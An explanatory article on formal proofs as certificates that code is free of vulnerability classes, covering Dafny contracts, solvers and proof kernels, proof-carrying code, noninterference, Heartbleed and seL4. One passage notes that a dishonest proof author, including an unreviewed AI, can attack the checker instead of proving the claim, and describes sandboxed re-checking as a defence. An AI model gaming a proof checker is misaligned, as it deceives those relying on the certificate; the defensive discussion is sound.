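# AI-written formal proofs as certificates that code is free of classes of vulnerability

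## What a proof about code is, and why it can serve as a certificate

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a program behaves. It starts from a specification, which states precisely, in a formal language, what the code must do or must never do. A person or a program then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a separate program checks that proof. The code, specification and proof together form a certificate, because a third party who receives all three can rerun the check. For decades specialists wrote such proofs by hand, most famously for the operating-system kernel seL4 and the cryptographic library HACL*. Language models now write them too, including for cryptographic software in production use. Such proofs matter for computer security because testing leaves open whether a piece of code is free of a whole class of vulnerabilities, or flaws that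 an attacker can exploit.

### Confirming a bug and certifying its absence

Once someone finds a vulnerability, anyone can confirm it by running the program on an input that triggers it, but no single input can show that a program has no vulnerabilities. Passing a million tests shows only how the program behaves on those million inputs, and an attacker can choose a different one. Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

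Dijkstra's example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2^54 pairs of integers, at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the mechanism's internal structure rather than treat it as a black box. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception, which is that if a function has a finite set of inputs, trying them all is a proof. That works for a function of one byte, which has 256 inputs, but not for a parser that reads network packets of any length.

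### One function and its contract

Reading an array outside its bounds is a good test case because it is both simple and dangerous. In C such accesses lead to security vulnerabilities and crashes, while Java checks the index at run time and raises an exception that ends the program, as *Lightweight Verification of Array Indexing* explains. Here is a function that reads element i of an array, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

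```
method Read(a: array<int>, i: int) returns (x: int)
  requires 0 <= i < a.Length
  ensures x == a[i]
{
  x := a[i];
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. Together they form the function's contract. According to Dafny's introductory guide, the caller must establish the precondition and may then assume the postcondition, while the body may assume the precondition and must establish the postcondition. The verifier checks each method separately. When it checks a caller of `Read`, it uses only the contract of `Read` and ignores the body.

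Dafny attaches a condition to the expression `a[i]` whether or not the programmer wrote any contract: the index must lie inside the array. From this condition, and from what must be true when execution reaches that line, the verifier generates a proof obligation, a logical formula that must hold if the code is to meet its specification. With n for the length of the array, the obligation is:

for all integers i and n: (0 ≤ i and i < n) implies (0 ≤ i and i < n)

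That is trivially true. Without the `requires` line, the left-hand side disappears, i = −1 makes the formula false, and the verifier rejects the function. Viper's *Verifying programs with arrays*, a tutorial for Gobra (a verifier for Go), gives a similar example. A small function reads from an array of five elements, and the main program calls it with the indices −1, 1 and 10. The Go compiler accepts the program, which then stops with an error when it runs. Gobra reports before the program runs that the index might be negative. Once the programmer adds the bounds to the contract, Gobra accepts the function and instead requires each call to satisfy them, which the calls with −1 and 10 do not.

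The check covers every input because the variables i and n in the formula stand for all values. Most verifiers decide such formulas with an SMT solver, an automatic program such as Z3. The verifier gives the solver the negation of the obligation, and the solver searches for values that would make the negation true. For `Read`, those values would have to put i both inside and outside the range. The solver derives the contradiction and returns "unsatisfiable" without enumerating any arrays.

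Loops need one more ingredient, since the verifier cannot know in advance how often a loop will run. This method adds up an array by calling `Read`:

```
method Sum(a: array<int>) returns (s: int)
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i
  {
    var x := Read(a, i);
    s := s + x;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `invariant` line states a loop invariant, which must be true before and after every pass. Three obligations follow. First, the invariant holds on entry, since 0 ≤ 0. Second, each pass preserves it, since 0 ≤ i and i < n imply 0 ≤ i + 1. Third, at the call, the invariant and the loop condition together imply the precondition of `Read`. By mathematical induction, these three small formulas cover any number of passes. If the programmer had made the classic off-by-one error and written `i <= a.Length` in the loop condition, the third obligation would require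 that i ≤ n implies i < n. This fails at i = n, where the loop would read one place past the end of the array.

A post on the Dafny blog gives a method that computes an integer square root by counting r upwards, with the postcondition r² ≤ N < (r+1)². The code and specification are both correct, but Dafny cannot complete the proof until someone adds the loop invariant r² ≤ N. A rejection can therefore mean that the program is wrong, that the specification is wrong, or that both are correct and the proof needs a hint such as an invariant.

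The obligations in `Sum` concern the absence of run-time errors: the code never overflows, reads outside its arrays or uses uninitialised data. (Overflow cannot occur here because Dafny's `int` has no upper limit.) The postcondition of `Read` also requires functional correctness, meaning that the code computes exactly what the specification describes for every permitted input. `Sum` has no postcondition, so a version that returned 0 for every array would also pass the verifier. For this reason, the specification itself needs to be checked too.

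### Two families of tools

Dafny belongs to a family of verification languages that send their proof obligations to a solver. Verus does this for Rust, GNATprove for SPARK (a subset of Ada), and F* for its own functional language. The programmer writes code, contracts and invariants, and never sees a proof if the solver succeeds. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes how Verus translates a Rust program through several intermediate languages into queries for the solver Z3, and accepts a function if Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for each of its queries. The user therefore has to trust both the translation and the solver, which are large code bases that change quickly. Z3 has had dozens of soundness bugs, which can let a false claim pass as proved.

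Dijkstra's asymmetry also applies to a solver's answers. A solver that returns "satisfiable" can supply the values, which anyone can check by plugging them in, but one that returns "unsatisfiable" provides no evidence to check by default.

In proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, the user or an automatic procedure the user calls builds an explicit proof step by step, and a small component called the kernel checks it. In Lean, the obligation for `Read` has the proof `fun h => h`, a function that takes evidence for the left-hand side and returns it as evidence for the right. The kernel confirms that this function has the type corresponding to the formula. As long as the kernel works correctly, a bug in the automation that found a proof cannot produce a false theorem.

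The kernels come in two designs. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) compares them. Its author, Lawrence Paulson, created Isabelle and defends its design. Rocq and Lean construct a complete low-level proof that an independent program can check later. A sceptic who distrusts the system can write that program, and then needs to trust only the program and the logic. Isabelle follows a design that Robin Milner devised in the 1970s, when proofs filled computers' memory. It saves memory by keeping the theorems and discarding the proof steps. The programming language's type system guarantees that only the kernel's inference rules can create a theorem, but the sceptic has to trust Isabelle's own kernel.

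A small kernel can still have bugs. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) proved parts of a Lean kernel correct and in the process found a soundness bug, which has since been fixed. The usual remedy is to check proofs with several independent kernels. Lean's developers (2026) list kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, reasoning that a disagreement between two of them exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

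The families differ less when the solver writes out proofs that other programs can check. Philipp extended Z3 to write a proof with each "unsatisfiable" result, and had separate, verified checkers examine those proofs. The checkers accepted the proofs for all 3,726 queries from 20 Verus packages. For those queries, the solver no longer has to be trusted, but most of Verus's translation from Rust still does. The packages were mostly small examples and the checkers themselves, so the result may not hold for Verus code in general.

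### Why the author does not matter

Philipp also gives a miniature that shows how finding a proof differs from checking one. Take two unknowns x and y, each true or false, and four constraints:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No assignment satisfies all four constraints. The proof has two steps, each listed with the constraints it uses. Step 5 is the claim "x", based on constraints 1 and 2. If x were false, constraint 1 would force y to be true, which would violate constraint 2. Step 6 is a contradiction, based on step 5 and constraints 3 and 4. Since x is true, constraint 3 forces y to be true, which violates constraint 4.

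A checker only follows the proof's citations, without searching, so each step is mechanical. The solver had to search for which constraints to combine and in what order, which can take hours or fail when there are thousands of unknowns. Checking can still take a long time because proofs can be large. Some in Philipp's tests ran to 4.6 gigabytes.

The check does not depend on who wrote the proof, because its only inputs are the code, the specification and the proof. A less skilled author fails more often and takes longer, but any proof that passes the check is as good as an expert's. Leonardo de Moura (2026), the chief architect of Lean, demonstrates the check on a deliberately wrong proof in his talk *Lean*. A number n is odd if some k satisfies n = 2k + 1, and the proof uses k = 2 to claim that 3 is odd. Lean's kernel rejects the proof because 2 · 2 + 1 is 5.

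People still have to check the statement being proved. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof is beyond most readers but whose statement is short. A human needs to verify only that the formal version expresses the theorem faithfully. Philipp worked this way. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote every theory, proof and line of code. A human reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the proofs.

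Proof checking protects less well against dishonest authors than against incompetent ones, because a dishonest author can attack the checking process instead of supplying a proof. Lean's reference manual separates honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs among the malicious. For high-risk cases it recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox (an isolated environment), exports it, and replays it outside the sandbox with Lean's kernel, an external checker or both. It also confirms that the proved statement matches the user's. The user must still trust that the logic is sound, that the sandbox and comparator's own code work, that the checkers used don't all share a bug, and that the statement is written correctly. So a proof can be trusted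 regardless of its author only if the author controls neither the statement nor the checker.

### Proof-carrying code

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) gave the first full statement of this idea for untrusted code. Necula considered a computer that has to run a program from a stranger. A digital signature would show who produced the program, but trusted people also make mistakes, and some act maliciously. Necula instead required the stranger to prove that the program is safe. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) had already presented the mechanism for an operating-system kernel that accepts binaries from applications.

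The consumer of the code publishes a safety policy, which consists of rules for permitted operations and a contract for the foreign function. The producer compiles the program, annotates its loops with invariants, and computes the proof obligation, which Necula calls the "verification condition". The producer then proves the obligation and ships the proof with the binary. The consumer recomputes the obligation from the code it received, checks that the proof proves exactly that formula, and then runs the program without further safety checks.

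Recomputing the obligation protects the consumer against tampering. If someone alters the code, the obligation generally changes and the old proof no longer fits. If someone alters both code and proof and the check still succeeds, the new code also satisfies the policy, so the consumer is no less safe. Necula tried this method on a hand-optimised assembly routine that sums a list, and on filters that select network packets inside an operating-system kernel. The filters ran faster than equivalents in the interpreted language then in use, which relied on run-time checks for safety. The consumer has to trust the policy, the generator of obligations and the proof checker, and a simple version of the checker took only a couple of pages of code. Appel and Felty (1999) later reduced what the consumer must trust by proving a language's typing rules as lemmas, whereas earlier systems had built them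 into the logic.

The weak point of Necula's scheme was producing the proofs. He named finding loop invariants and contracts as the main difficulty, and doubted that general program verification would scale to realistically sized programs. He put more hope in compilers that generate a proof along with the code. But his scheme lets the producer use any method, however slow or unreliable, because the consumer sees only the result. A language model that proposes invariants and tries again after each rejection can therefore serve as the producer without any change on the consumer's side. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) applies the same arrangement to the actions of AI agents. The consumer fixes a policy, and the agent must attach a certificate to each action it proposes.

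### The form of the claim

Every certificate of this kind supports the claim that particular code meets a particular specification, given a trusted base. The trusted base is everything whose correctness the proof relies on but does not establish. Some recent systems write it down. For example, *LARK* (2026), which verifies AI-written programs for graphics processors, produces certificates that each contain a list of premises and a Lean-checked proof. It exports each certificate as a project that anyone can re-check without LARK, along with a report of the trusted assumptions.

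The full claim for the method `Sum` would be that it never reads outside the bounds of any array passed to it, assuming that Dafny translates the program into obligations correctly, that Z3 is right when it returns "unsatisfiable", and that the compiler and hardware execute the program according to Dafny's semantics.

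## Which kinds of vulnerability can be ruled out by a theorem

Dafny generated the bounds obligations for `Sum` itself, but a proof that `Sum` adds correctly would need a postcondition from the programmer. Classes of vulnerability also differ in how much of the specification people must write. For memory errors, a tool can generate the whole specification from the code. For other classes, people have to specify the correct result, who may do what, or which data are secret.

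### How much specification each class needs

Memory errors need the least specification, because what counts as an error does not depend on the program's purpose. No program should read outside an array, use memory after freeing it, or read a variable before storing a value in it. *Verified Low-Level Programming Embedded in F\** (Protzenko, Zinzindohoué et al., 2017) presents Low\*, a subset of F\* that compiles to C. Its library functions for reading and freeing a reference both require the reference to be live, meaning present in the current memory. After a call to `free`, the reference is no longer live, so a second `free` or a later read fails type checking. Every Low\* program that passes the type checker is memory safe, whatever it computes.

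Integer overflow also has a generic specification, that each result must fit its machine type. For example, the Low* version of Poly1305, an algorithm that computes a short tag so that a receiver can detect changes to a message, stores each 130-bit number as five 26-bit pieces, called limbs, in 32-bit words. The six spare bits let the code add several numbers before it carries. The sum of 64 full limbs is 64 × (2^26 − 1) = 2^32 − 64, which still fits, but adding a 65th could overflow. Any program that adds unsigned 32-bit numbers has the same obligation to keep the sum below 2^32, so the programmer does not have to specify it, but may have to supply invariants to prove it.

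To rule out errors in an algorithm, a proof has to cover more than memory safety and overflow. Poly1305, for example, calculates modulo 2^130 − 5, so 0 and 2^130 − 5 represent the same number, although both fit in 130 bits. The code has to convert its result to a single form before it outputs a tag. Code that omits this step can output a wrong tag even if it stays inside its arrays and never overflows. Excluding this mistake requires a specification of the correct tag. Protzenko and colleagues defined the tag as a polynomial of the message and the key, and proved that the low-level code computes that polynomial. They note that in 2016 alone OpenSSL's Poly1305 had two correctness bugs and a buffer overflow.

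Some algorithms have no such independent definition. The standard for the ChaCha20 cipher gives only pseudocode, so the specification in F* is that pseudocode rewritten as pure functions, which one can run against the standard's test vectors. Similarly, a parser's specification is a formal description of the message format, and the theorem is that the parser accepts exactly the valid messages and extracts the right fields.

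Broken access control needs a policy, which no algorithm standard contains. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, express access control as a condition on every step i of every run:

rights required for operation i ⊆ M[subject, object]

Here M is the access control matrix, a table of each user's rights to each object, as it stands just before the operation. Every system uses the same formula with its own matrix. If a hospital's matrix mistakenly lets receptionists read psychiatric notes, code that enforces the matrix perfectly will show them the notes. A tool could extract the rights that the existing code grants, but these would include any the code grants by mistake.

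### Why leaks concern pairs of runs

A single run is enough to break any of the rules above. If a run reads past an array or opens a forbidden file, it is bad whatever other runs do. Confidentiality works differently, as a small program from Dardinier and Müller (2023), in *Hyper Hoare Logic*, illustrates. The variable h is secret and l is public:

```
if (h > 0) { l := 1 } else { l := 0 }
```

With h = 5, the program ends with l = 1. That run alone doesn't show a leak, because a program that always sets l to 1 would produce the same result and leak nothing. The leak shows only when we compare the first run with another, such as h = −5, which ends with l = 0. An observer who reads l learns whether h was positive.

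The property that excludes this is noninterference: two runs that differ only in their secrets look the same to the observer. Write C(l, h) for what the observer sees when a deterministic program C runs with public input l and secret input h. Then noninterference is

for all l, h₁ and h₂: C(l, h₁) = C(l, h₂)

Goguen and Meseguer, who introduced noninterference, defined it to mean that removing every command by users with high clearance does not change what users with low clearance observe. Clarkson and Schneider call such conditions hyperproperties, because they apply to a system's whole set of runs rather than to each run separately. *Hypercontracts* (2021) points out that a counterexample to noninterference consists of two runs.

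This is awkward for most verifiers, whose contracts relate the start of one run to its end. *Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification* (2009) describes a way round the problem called self-composition. One appends a copy of the program with all variables renamed, so that a single run of the combined program contains two runs of the original. An ordinary contract then has the precondition l = l′ and the postcondition l = l′. For the program above, the obligation is

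for all integers h and h′: (1 if h > 0, else 0) = (1 if h′ > 0, else 0)

This is false for h = 1 and h′ = 0, and a solver finds such values immediately. Other logics have built-in contracts about several runs. Dardinier and Müller's logic covers sets of runs of any size, and *Hyper Separation Logic* (2026) deals with noninterference for programs that allocate and free memory. The developers of seL4 proved an information-flow theorem for their kernel by hand.

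Noninterference is often too strict. A login prompt has to reveal whether a password was right, and a ciphertext depends on the key and the message. In such cases the specification needs exceptions, and whoever writes them decides how much the program may reveal.

Noninterference is also too strict for some programs that make random or otherwise unpredictable choices. Dardinier and Müller describe a program that adds an arbitrary integer y to the secret h and publishes the sum. The sum reveals nothing definite about h, but the program violates noninterference because two runs with the same public input can publish different values. It does satisfy a weaker property, generalized noninterference, which requires that for any two runs with the same public input, there is a third run with the secret of one and the public output of the other.

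Generalized noninterference, the weaker property, may not carry over from a design to its implementation, so someone has to prove it again for the final code. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit h, without fixing which. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is, so the design is secure. But the design also permits an implementation that always outputs h, which leaks the secret. Memory safety and the strict formula above do carry over to any implementation that only narrows the design's choices.

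### Secret independence by typing

Besides reading a program's output, attackers can measure how long it runs or watch which parts of memory it uses, and recover keys from the differences. Such flaws are also common outside cryptography. *Empirical Analysis of Software Vulnerabilities Causing Timing Side Channels* (2023) reports that only 30.45% of the vulnerabilities it examined were in cryptographic libraries.

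To cover these attackers, C(l, h) has to include what they can measure. Protzenko and colleagues include the direction of every branch and the address of every read and write, and call this record a trace. Secret independence then means that two runs that differ only in secrets produce identical traces.

The program's types keep secrets from affecting branches or array accesses, so nobody has to compare runs with different secrets. Secret numbers have an abstract type, `limb`, and the program can handle them only through functions from a small library. None of these functions returns an ordinary number or truth value computed from a secret. A branch condition must be an ordinary truth value and an array index must be an ordinary number, so the type checker rejects any program that uses a `limb` for either. Even a comparison must return a secret. For example, the library's `eq_mask` returns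 2^26 − 1 (26 ones in binary) if its two arguments are equal and 0 if they differ.

Poly1305 uses such masks when it converts a number to a single form. The code must subtract 2^130 − 5 if the number is at least that large. With an `if`, the running time would reveal whether the subtraction took place. The Low* code instead computes a mask that is all ones if the subtraction is needed and zero otherwise, combines it with 2^130 − 5 using a bitwise AND, and always subtracts the result. It therefore runs the same instructions whether it subtracts 2^130 − 5 or zero.

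Protzenko and colleagues proved on paper that every well-typed program in their core language has secret-independent traces, provided that the library functions do. They also proved that the translation preserves traces down to Clight, the subset of C from which the verified compiler CompCert starts. Neither theorem covers running time. To conclude that secrets do not affect it, one must also assume that each instruction takes equally long for all operands, which is false for division on many processors, and that the compiler adds no secret-dependent branches. *Breaking Bad* (2024) shows that ordinary compilers can break constant-time code. Hardware can also leak secrets in other ways.

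Type systems also reject some harmless programs, and *The Next 700 Relational Program Logics* (2019) gives this as a reason to use program logics instead. For example, `l := h; l := 0` always ends with l = 0, so it satisfies noninterference for the final output. A type system that forbids copying a secret (h) into a public variable (l) still rejects it.

### A request that claims more than it carries

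Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL, shows how a memory-safety error can breach confidentiality. OpenSSL implements TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, attribute Heartbleed to a missing bounds check that let attackers read servers' private memory. When Heartbleed became public in 2014, up to 66% of all websites were vulnerable.

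The flaw was in the heartbeat extension, which *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012) defines. One side sends a payload, and the other returns it to show that the connection still works. Each message contains a one-byte type, a two-byte payload length, the payload, and at least 16 bytes of padding. The sender fills in the length field and can enter a number that doesn't match the payload's actual length.

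Here is a simplified handler in Dafny that trusts it. It returns only the payload, without a header or padding:

```
type byte = x: int | 0 <= x < 256

method Reply(rec: array<byte>) returns (reply: array<byte>)
  requires rec.Length >= 19
{
  var p := 256 * rec[1] + rec[2];
  reply := new byte[p];
  var i := 0;
  while i < p
    invariant 0 <= i
  {
    reply[i] := rec[3 + i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
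}
```

The variable p is the claimed length, which can reach 65,535 because it occupies two bytes. With n for the length of the record, the access `rec[3 + i]` produces this obligation:

for all integers n, p and i: (n ≥ 19 and 0 ≤ i and i < p and p ≤ 65,535) implies 3 + i < n

No assumption on the left relates p to n, so the obligation fails. A request with 4 bytes of payload and 16 of padding is 1 + 2 + 4 + 16 = 23 bytes long, at indices 0 to 22. If its length field is set to 16,000, the first 4 passes of the loop copy the payload and the next 16 copy the padding. At i = 20 the loop reads index 23, one past the end. In C, the loop would go on to copy 15,980 bytes from the memory after the record.

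The last index the loop reads is 3 + (p − 1) = p + 2, and the last valid index is n − 1, so the bounds condition is p + 2 ≤ n − 1, or 3 + p ≤ n. If the method returns an empty reply whenever 3 + p > n, the obligation becomes true for all values and Dafny accepts the code.

The code from OpenSSL 1.0.1g that iceKing quotes in *padding about openssl heartbleed* fixed Heartbleed by discarding a message if 1 + 2 + p + 16 > n, where p is the claimed payload length and n is the length of the message. A weaker check that left out the 16 bytes of padding would let a 23-byte request claim a 20-byte payload and receive its own padding back. This violates the standard but stays within array bounds, so a memory-safety proof would still succeed, and only a functional specification of the protocol would expose the error.

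Now suppose that the server allocates one buffer of 16,384 bytes when it starts and writes each incoming record over the beginning of the previous one. The method receives the whole buffer and the number n of bytes that have just arrived:

```
method ReplyReused(buf: array<byte>, n: int) returns (reply: array<byte>)
  requires 19 <= n <= buf.Length
{
  var p := 256 * buf[1] + buf[2];
  if 3 + p > buf.Length { return new byte[0]; }
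  reply := new byte[p];
  var i := 0;
  while i < p
    invariant 0 <= i
  {
    reply[i] := buf[3 + i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The programmer has compared p with the size of the buffer instead of the size of the message. The method is now memory safe, because i < p and 3 + p ≤ `buf.Length` imply 3 + i < `buf.Length`, so every access lies inside the array. But if the same 23-byte request sets p to 16,000, the check still passes, because 16,003 is less than the buffer length of 16,384. The reply then contains 20 bytes from the request and 15,980 from the rest of the buffer, which may still hold another user's password from an earlier record.

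The leak violates noninterference if the specification treats the first n bytes of the buffer as public to the sender and the rest as secret. If two runs receive the same request but index 23 of the buffer holds 65 in one and 66 in the other, position 20 of the reply differs in the same way, so the property fails. If the method instead discards every request with 19 + p > n, it copies only bytes from the first n, and the property holds.

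A functional specification can also rule out the leak, but only if it mentions n. The leaking version satisfies the reasonable-sounding postcondition "`reply[i]` equals `buf[3 + i]` for every i below p".

Memory safety still reduces the damage when a program leaks data from a reused buffer. Arcieri, in *Would Rust have prevented Heartbleed?*, compares the original bug with a version in Rust, a memory-safe language, that reuses a buffer. The Rust version exposes the contents of one bounded buffer, whereas Heartbleed could expose anything in the process's memory, including the server's private keys. Florian Weimer remarked, in a message that Wheeler (2014) answered in *Re: Thoughts on Shellshock and beyond*, that programs in memory-safe languages often reuse buffers to keep the garbage collector from slowing input and output. A 2026 advisory in the RustSec database describes a similar leak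 in zstd, a compression package for Rust, in which data from an abandoned stream leaks into the next stream on a reused context.

### Availability, injection, protocols and business rules

A theorem can rule out some kinds of denial of service. In the 2017 version of Low*, postconditions apply only if a function returns, so a function that runs forever satisfies all of them. F* can also prove termination, which rules out infinite loops but not loops that take a year to finish. Clarkson and Schneider's definition of guaranteed service has the same weakness, because it requires only that every request eventually receive a response. A useful theorem would bound the number of steps and the amount of memory. Low* models memory as infinite, so a verified program can still stop with a fatal error when real memory runs out.

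Injection attacks make a program pass on data that another program interprets as commands. Suppose a website puts the name x between quotation marks in a database query. If x is `' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes true for every row. The theorem to prove is that, for every x, the finished query parses as a single comparison between the name column and the value x. The proof requires a formal grammar of the query language, and it covers a real database only if the database's parser follows that grammar.

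Errors in protocol logic can persist even if every function is correct. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* mentions that formal verification helped find a way for an adversary to impersonate a client in a draft of TLS 1.3. Proofs about protocols need a model of the attacker and usually rest on unproved assumptions about the ciphers. Protzenko and colleagues combined ChaCha20 and Poly1305 to protect the secrecy and integrity of messages. Their argument bounds an attacker's chance of defeating the combination by roughly the sum of the small probabilities of breaking each part. They also proved that their code never reuses a nonce, a number that must be different for each message under the same key.

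For business logic, the hard part is knowing what to prove. A shop's code may refund the same order twice and still follow its written rules exactly. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* makes the general point that AI could help people formalise what they want from software, but they still need to know what they want.

| Class | Theorem | Who writes the specification | What stays uncovered |
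|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access, use after free, uninitialised reads | Every access is to live, initialised memory within bounds | The tool | Stale data in a live buffer; unverified code linked to the program |
| Integer overflow | Every result fits its machine type | The tool | Wrong formulas whose results fit |
| Parser and algorithm errors | The output matches a defined function or format for every permitted input | The programmer, usually from a standard | Errors in the standard or in its formal version |
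| Broken access control | Every operation is within the requester's rights | The system's owner | Wrong entries in the policy; stolen passwords |
| Leaks through output | Noninterference | Whoever decides what is secret | Permitted exceptions; channels outside the model |
| Leaks through timing | Secret-independent branches and addresses | The library's author, by choosing secret types | Instruction timing, compilers and hardware |
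| Denial of service | Termination, or bounds on steps and memory | The programmer | Floods of valid requests |
| Injection | Input stays a single value in the parsed command | Whoever formalises the command language | Interpreters that deviate from the grammar |
| Protocol logic | A defined attacker succeeds with at most a small probability | Cryptographers | Broken ciphers; attackers outside the model |
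| Business logic | The code follows the stated rules | The organisation | Missing or mistaken rules |

### How common the classes are

In a 2021 study, Blessing and colleagues examined 312 vulnerabilities published from 2010 to 2020 in eight cryptographic libraries written in C and C++. Of the 274 vulnerabilities labelled with a type of error, they attributed 37.2% to memory safety issues and only 27.2% to cryptographic issues. Cryptographic issues made up 3.6% to 11.1% of the most severe vulnerabilities, depending on the version of the severity score.

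The 37.2% is only a rough estimate of the share of vulnerabilities that a tool-supplied specification would rule out. It combines buffer errors with resource management errors, some of which a proof of memory safety may not cover. It also leaves out numeric errors, which may include overflows. The counts depend on reporting. OpenSSL had 153 entries, while its offshoots LibreSSL and BoringSSL had six and one, although the study confirmed that both had more vulnerabilities than those counts show.

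*Cryptography in the Wild*, a 2024 paper by the same team (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner), found that memory safety issues caused or worsened 48.4% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ libraries. Across libraries in all languages, cryptographic design and implementation accounted for 27.5% of vulnerabilities, and side channels, such as timing, for a further 19.4%. The higher memory figure does not establish a trend, because "caused or worsened" is a broader criterion than the database labels used in 2021. The side-channel figure matters more here because memory safety does not address that class at all.

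A recent batch of OpenSSL flaws has a similar mix. An AI system from the company AISLE found all twelve vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced on 27 January 2026 (AISLE, quoted in Schneier 2026, *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*). They include memory corruption, crashes, memory exhaustion and an encryption flaw (Tom's Hardware, *AI-assisted cybersecurity team discovers 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities*). One of the twelve resembles Heartbleed in its cause. The code did not validate parameters in a file, which could lead to a stack buffer overflow (OpenSSL, *Vulnerabilities 3.6*).

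Memory errors account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft catalogues each year, about 70% of Chromium's serious security bugs, and 66.3% of the vulnerabilities that Apple fixed in iOS 12, according to figures collected in Gaynor's *What science can tell us about C and C++'s security*. Writers on verification often give 70% as the share of all vulnerabilities, as *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* does, but Gaynor's figures describe particular products. Little can be inferred from them about software in memory-safe languages, and the share is lower in cryptographic libraries.

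Many cryptographic failures also occur outside the libraries. *Why does cryptographic software fail?* (2014) examined 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities and found that 17% were in libraries. The other 83% were in applications that misused a library, so a certificate for the library's code would not have prevented them.

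## What seL4 and HACL* proved by hand, and at what cost

The seL4 and HACL* papers present proofs of functional correctness as well as memory safety, and report how much code, proof and labour this took.

### From specification to C

An operating-system kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant) runs with full access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which manages only memory, threads, messages and access rights, and leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (*seL4*, 2009) used Isabelle to prove that the microkernel's C code follows a formal specification.

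The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines of Isabelle, describes what each system call does. The executable specification, 13,000 lines, adds the data structures and algorithms. The team wrote it as a Haskell prototype, and a tool translated the prototype into Isabelle. The third is the C code, 8,700 lines that the team wrote by hand from the prototype.

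The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, shows how the levels differ. Suppose threads T1 and T2 can run, T1 has the higher priority, and T3 is waiting for a message. The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that can run, or none, so it permits T1, T2 or idling. The executable specification searches the queues in order of priority and picks T1. The C code does the same with linked lists.

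To compare two levels, the team defined a relation R between their states. Among much else, R requires both levels to agree on which threads can run. Write σ for states of the upper level, s for states of the lower level, and an arrow for one step of execution. The lower level refines the upper one if R holds at the start and

for all σ, s and s′: (R(σ, s) and s → s′) implies that some σ′ exists with σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′)

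One level refines another if every step it takes matches a step that the upper level permits. If the C code ever chose T3, no permitted step would match and the proof would fail. Klein and colleagues proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

That conclusion is only as strong as the abstract specification. For example, a kernel that always idled would satisfy the abstract description of the scheduler, and only the executable specification rules it out.

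The seL4 proof excludes several classes of bug. For each pointer access in the C code, the team had to prove in Isabelle that the pointer is not null and is correctly aligned. They also proved that every system call finishes, which rules out infinite loops in the kernel. The abstract specification defines the format of each call's arguments and the errors the kernel reports, so C code that skipped a check would violate the specification. Buffer overflows triggered by malicious arguments are impossible for the same reason. The model allows user programs to change the memory they can access in any way, so these results hold however hostile the programs are.

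The proof covers 7,500 lines of the kernel's C code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. It does not cover the other 1,200 lines of C, which start the kernel at boot, or a further 600 lines of assembly. The 2009 proof assumes that this unverified code, the compiler and the hardware work correctly.

### Down to the binary

The processor runs the compiler's output rather than the C code. Heiser (2026) points out that the compiler, GCC, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and that nothing guarantees it interprets C as the proof assumes.

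Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe two attempts to remove this assumption. They first compiled seL4 with the verified compiler CompCert, but the verified kernel crashed because of an assumption about GCC in the scripts for the linker, the program that assembles the final binary. The team fixed this easily, but CompCert also assumes that programs strictly follow the C standard, which kernels deliberately do not.

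The team then compared the finished binary directly with the C code. One tool translates each function's machine instructions back into logic, using a detailed model of the Arm processor. Another converts both versions of the function into a common format, and two SMT solvers try to prove that the binary version refines the C version. With GCC's moderate optimisation setting, the proof succeeded for every function the original proof had covered, except for those that control the hardware directly. With the stronger setting that seL4 normally used, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions at the time. For a binary that passes, users have to trust the comparison tools and the processor model instead of the compiler.

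### Integrity and confidentiality

A system designer cannot tell directly from functional correctness whether one program can tamper with another. In seL4 this depends on capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each grant certain rights to one object, such as a page of memory. A running system contains a great many capabilities, so the team summarised them in a policy that sorts all threads and objects into labelled groups and lists each group's rights over the others.

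Take a drone whose camera software and flight control both run on seL4. The policy p has the labels "camera" and "flight", and lets the camera software read some of flight control's memory but not write to it. Write authority(p, s) if the capabilities in state s grant no more than p allows, and integrity(p, s, s′) if every change between s and s′ is one that p permits. For each step s → s′ that the kernel takes on behalf of the camera software, the theorems give

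authority(p, s) implies (authority(p, s′) and integrity(p, s, s′))

So the camera software cannot alter flight control's memory in this step. It also cannot acquire the right to do so, which means the premise holds again for the next step and the result extends to any number of system calls. The theorems place conditions on the policy. For example, no group may have the right to pass capabilities to another.

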